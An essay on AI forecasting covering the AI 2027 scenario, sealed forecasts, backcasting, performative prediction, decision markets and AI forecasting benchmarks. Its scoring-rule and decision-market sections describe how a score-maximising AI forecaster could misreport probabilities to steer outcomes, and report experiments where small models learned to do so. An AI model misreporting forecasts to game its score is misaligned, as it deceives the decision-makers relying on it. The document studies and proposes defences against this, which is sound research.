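The two endings of *AI 2027* are a weak safeguard against steering the outcome. The catastrophic ending was written first, and the more hopeful one, added later, starts from roughly the same premises, so readers can see that the same technical progress could have opposite results. But both endings follow a single story that runs to late 2027, so neither covers a world in which AI progress stalls or governments act in 2026. The story gives no probabilities for the endings, and a committee chooses between them by a six-to-four vote one way or the other. In the conversation published by Reboot, Huang found it bleak that two people's votes should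 decide between human extinction and a golden age. The endings therefore show readers that the future is open only at a moment when almost none of them will have any say.

The scenario's date caused a misunderstanding that a range could have prevented. Alexander had mentioned on his blog that the authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, but they did not add a note saying so to the scenario itself until November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

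### What Huang and Dai would prefer

Huang wanted *AI 2027* to explain what drives AI progress, so that readers who disagreed could see which step they disputed. Huang and Dai both wanted the story to mark the points where a company, a government or someone else could have acted differently, and Dai wanted each one to include the action that would have changed the outcome. Dai imagined something like a "choose your own adventure" book in which readers could explore many branches, and Huang thought AI could help write them. Huang's model was the war game, a role-playing exercise in which participants make decisions and immediately see the results. *AI 2027* was written by people who had run such games, but its readers got only the finished story.

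These changes would make a forecast more useful, though not necessarily less influential. A forecast that shows where people can act is meant to change what they do. It steers readers less than a single story does because they choose the direction themselves, and some may choose to speed AI up. A large set of branches can also mislead. If 9,000 out of 10,000 computer-generated futures end badly, that may reflect the programmer's assumptions and be very weak evidence about the world.

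There is some evidence that taking part in such exercises has benefits that only reading the results does not. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that scenario planning helps because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way. He also reports research by Philip Tetlock and two colleagues, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

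Huang also thinks that forecasts work best for narrow, well-defined outcomes, such as who will win an election. A Metaculus question about when machines will match humans shows the difficulty with broader ones. So that it can be settled, the question defines a match as an AI answering exam questions in physics, mathematics and computer science at least as well as three graduate students. That rule is reasonably clear, but few people would call an AI that meets it the equal of a human. A forecaster who publishes such a rule with a date should also explain how far the rule falls short of what readers care about.

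Sarma and colleagues suggest attaching triggers to a forecast, meaning observable events that would lead planners to reconsider it. One of their triggers is AI completing multi-week software projects without help. Triggers let officials prepare for an early date without committing to it, and give them a reason to revise the plan that doesn't depend on how alarmed people are at the time.

### Sealed forecasts and backcasting

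A forecaster who wants to test a method without influencing the outcome can keep the forecast secret until the event is over. British broadcasters do this with exit polls, which the law forbids them to publish until voting ends. The 2024 poll came within two seats of Labour's total, and no voter could have reacted to it.

A forecaster can easily seal a forecast by running the text through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters, and publishing the string. Later the forecaster releases the text, and anyone can run the same function to confirm that nobody has altered it. The text should include some random characters, because otherwise an outsider could try "2027", "2028" and so on until one produced the same string. The forecaster should also announce how many forecasts are under seal, because someone could seal ten different dates and open only the correct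 one without showing any skill at forecasting.

A sealed forecast can't help anyone prepare, so sealing makes no sense for a warning. It is more promising as a way to measure how much publishing a forecast affects the outcome. A forecasting group with 200 small questions, such as whether particular companies will release particular products by June, could publish its forecasts for a random half and seal the rest. If the published forecasts came true noticeably more often, publication would be the likely reason. This method wouldn't work for the arrival of very advanced AI, which happens only once.

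Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982 while studying energy policy. Britain's climate policy works the same way. In 2008 Parliament set an emissions target for 2050, and the government then worked back to a series of five-year limits. Britain met the first three, although a recession helped with the first.

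A backcast for AI might start from a 2035 in which independent inspectors check every very large training run. Before that, someone would have to train the inspectors and find a way to track the chips, and before that, several governments would have to agree to inspections. Backcasting is openly an attempt to steer the outcome, so it doesn't present a wish as a prediction. But it can't show whether the plan is feasible or can be carried out in time. That takes an ordinary forecast. For example, if AI can already do month-long tasks in 2027, a plan whose first negotiations begin in 2030 may be too late.

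### Why rewarding accuracy can reward steering

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score, which measures squared error, is proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent can expect a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70 percent, and 0.25 if she reports 90 percent.

This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the rain. If the true chance of an event is q and the published forecast is p, the expected Brier score is:

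(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50 percent. Usually the forecaster can change only the first part. But a forecaster with influence can also reduce the second by pushing the event towards certainty, as in the biased-coin example.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI publishes a probability of p, the chance of a run becomes p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9). The honest forecasts in this example are the formula's three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where the chance of a run equals the published probability.

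| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that cared only about its score would announce that a bank run was certain, even though it could have honestly forecast a 10 percent chance. The announcement would very probably destroy the bank, so it would exaggerate the risk only slightly.

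Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw in some situations, even when only one honest forecast exists. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it. Oesterheld and colleagues found that, for yes-or-no questions, they could design a proper rule to guarantee that the best-paid forecast is as close to honest as they liked, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. However, such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near 67 percent but a few cents for the same mistake near 50 percent. No proper rule can guarantee this closeness to honesty for questions with three or more possible outcomes,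 which include most questions about when something will happen, since the answer could be any of several years.

These problems matter most for a forecaster that knows it can influence events and cares only about its score. Few people are like that, but developers might train an AI that is. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote with such an AI in mind, because some safety researchers have proposed building powerful AIs that only answer questions. Their paper also identifies some arrangements that lead to honest forecasts. One is the repeated refitting that Perdomo and colleagues studied, which doesn't reward the forecaster for its effect on events. Another is a prediction market in which no single trader can move the price much.

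Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the first part of the formula, the gap between the forecast p and the probability q that it brought about. The AI would then lose points for announcing that a run is certain. But estimating q takes more than one outcome. With two independent outcomes Y₁ and Y₂, each counted as 1 or 0, the product (p − Y₁) × (p − Y₂) averages exactly (p − q)². The method therefore suits bank loans better than the one-off arrival of a technology. And since all three honest forecasts in the table would get a perfect score, the rule would not stop an AI from choosing the one that ruins the bank.

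### Decision markets

Forecasters who make conditional forecasts still have an incentive to steer the outcome, because their forecasts can influence which option someone chooses. In a decision market, for example, traders bet on what will happen under each option, and the organiser chooses the option with the best odds and refunds the bets on the others.

Suppose a minister must choose between two safety programmes, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with 25 percent. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the minister picks the better programme, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims the better programme has only a 20 percent chance, the minister picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the minister never tries the better programme. Hudson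 takes these probabilities from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who used a different score and got the same result. They proved that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest advice to someone who always picks the best-looking option.

There are several ways round this, each with a drawback. The minister can sometimes choose a programme at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but then the country sometimes gets a programme that looks bad. Or the minister can pay the forecaster according to how well the programme turns out, but this requires putting a value on every possible result.

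Hudson proposes hiring two forecasters and paying each for beating the other. If both are honest, they tie whichever programme the minister picks, so neither gains by steering the minister towards the one that is easier to predict. Suppose the minister always believes the more favourable forecast, and one forecaster gives the better programme a 20 percent chance while the other truthfully gives it 50. The minister still picks the better programme, and the liar's expected error is 0.34 against the rival's 0.25. Exaggerating the worse programme's chances also fails, because the minister would pick it and the exaggerator would lose to the honest rival. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of head-to-head scoring produces honest advice about the best option.

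Hudson tested the idea on small AI models that predicted the results of eight possible actions in an artificial environment. Models trained on an ordinary score learned to influence which action was chosen. Their predictions became less accurate across the full set of actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Models trained against a rival did not learn to influence the choice, and models that had already learned to do so stopped after the same training. The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real rivals don't, and nobody has shown that the method works when large decisions depend on it.

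### How well AI forecasters handle conditional questions

AI forecasters have become about as good as the best human forecasters at ordinary questions. Harford gives ForecastBench scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AIs, although the two groups answered different questions in different years. On this test, always answering 50 percent scores 50, and a perfect score is 100. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI entrants on Metaculus.

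According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought that AIs were improving but still behind the top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether AIs were better than an average smart person.

Newer evidence comes from simulated worlds, which researchers can replay as often as they like. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) paused eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about rival civilisations, and ran each one forward 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of later events. It asked 24 AI models for a forecast, revealed one fact about what happened next, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they often moved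 them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. No model beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and used the frequency of such events in other games.

The models did much better on a simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues asked the models how many people would catch a disease if a quarter, half or nine tenths of the population got a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a rule that ignored the vaccine, and their average error was about a quarter of that rule's. The models probably did better here because textbooks explain how vaccines slow epidemics. In both tests, the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could choose one, so the results may understate what the models can do.

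A freeze on training compute resembles the game more than the epidemic, since it has no textbook and no close precedent. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because every model it tested forecast well when a simulated event repeated the past but much less well when the event went beyond the range in the data. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) examines 40 policy questions that published research has answered, and finds that language models fail when the right answer is counterintuitive. Questions about AI policy could easily have such answers, for example if a limit on compute pushed developers to find better algorithms.

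The models in the game also underestimated growth. A quarter of outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 75th percentile, but in the longest-range forecasts 56 percent exceeded the models' 75th percentile. Todd found that human forecasters have made a similar mistake about AI. Someone who asks an AI when AI will reach some level should probably allow for an earlier date than it gives.

### Rewriting "AI will do month-long tasks by 2028"

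The table compares three of the possible meanings of this bare forecast, counting a month of work as 167 hours. The dates extend the latest figures using doubling times of 3.6, 4.3 and 7 months. The last column gives rough judgements based on the three trends and the noise and measurement error from earlier examples, with a small allowance for a plateau.

| Meaning | Latest figure | Dates on the three trends | Chance by the end of 2028 |
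|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent success on METR's tasks | About 40 hours, November 2026 | June 2027, August 2027, January 2028 | 90% |
| 80 percent success on METR's tasks | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | January 2028, May 2028, September 2029 | 60% |
| 80 percent success on work that OpenAI's staff delegate | About 12 minutes, October 2026 | September 2029, April 2030, June 2032 | 5% |

"By 2028" is ambiguous too, since it could mean the beginning or the end of the year. A forecaster who chose the first meaning might publish this:

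> There is a 90 percent chance that by 31 December 2028 METR will publish a 50 percent time horizon of at least 167 hours for some AI model. The chance that this happens by the end of 2027 is 65 percent, and the 80 percent range for the date runs from March 2027 to December 2028. These figures assume that companies keep expanding training compute at about the recent rate and that no government limits training runs. If governments freeze training compute at the start of 2027, the chance for the end of 2028 falls to about 60 percent, though that figure is much less certain because nobody has tried a freeze. Publishing this forecast should move the date by a few days at most. If METR stops measuring tasks this long, three judges, whose names appear below, will use other tests to decide whether the forecast came true. If the best horizon is still under 80 hours at the end of June 2027, we will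 lower these probabilities. Success on METR's tasks does not mean that an AI can do a month of ordinary office work unsupervised.

The forecaster would also list their employers, investments and funders, and put any recommendations in a separate document. The result is much longer than the original sentence, so most newspapers would cut it, but they might print a shorter version: "AI will probably manage month-long test tasks about half the time by the end of 2028, unless governments slow it down."
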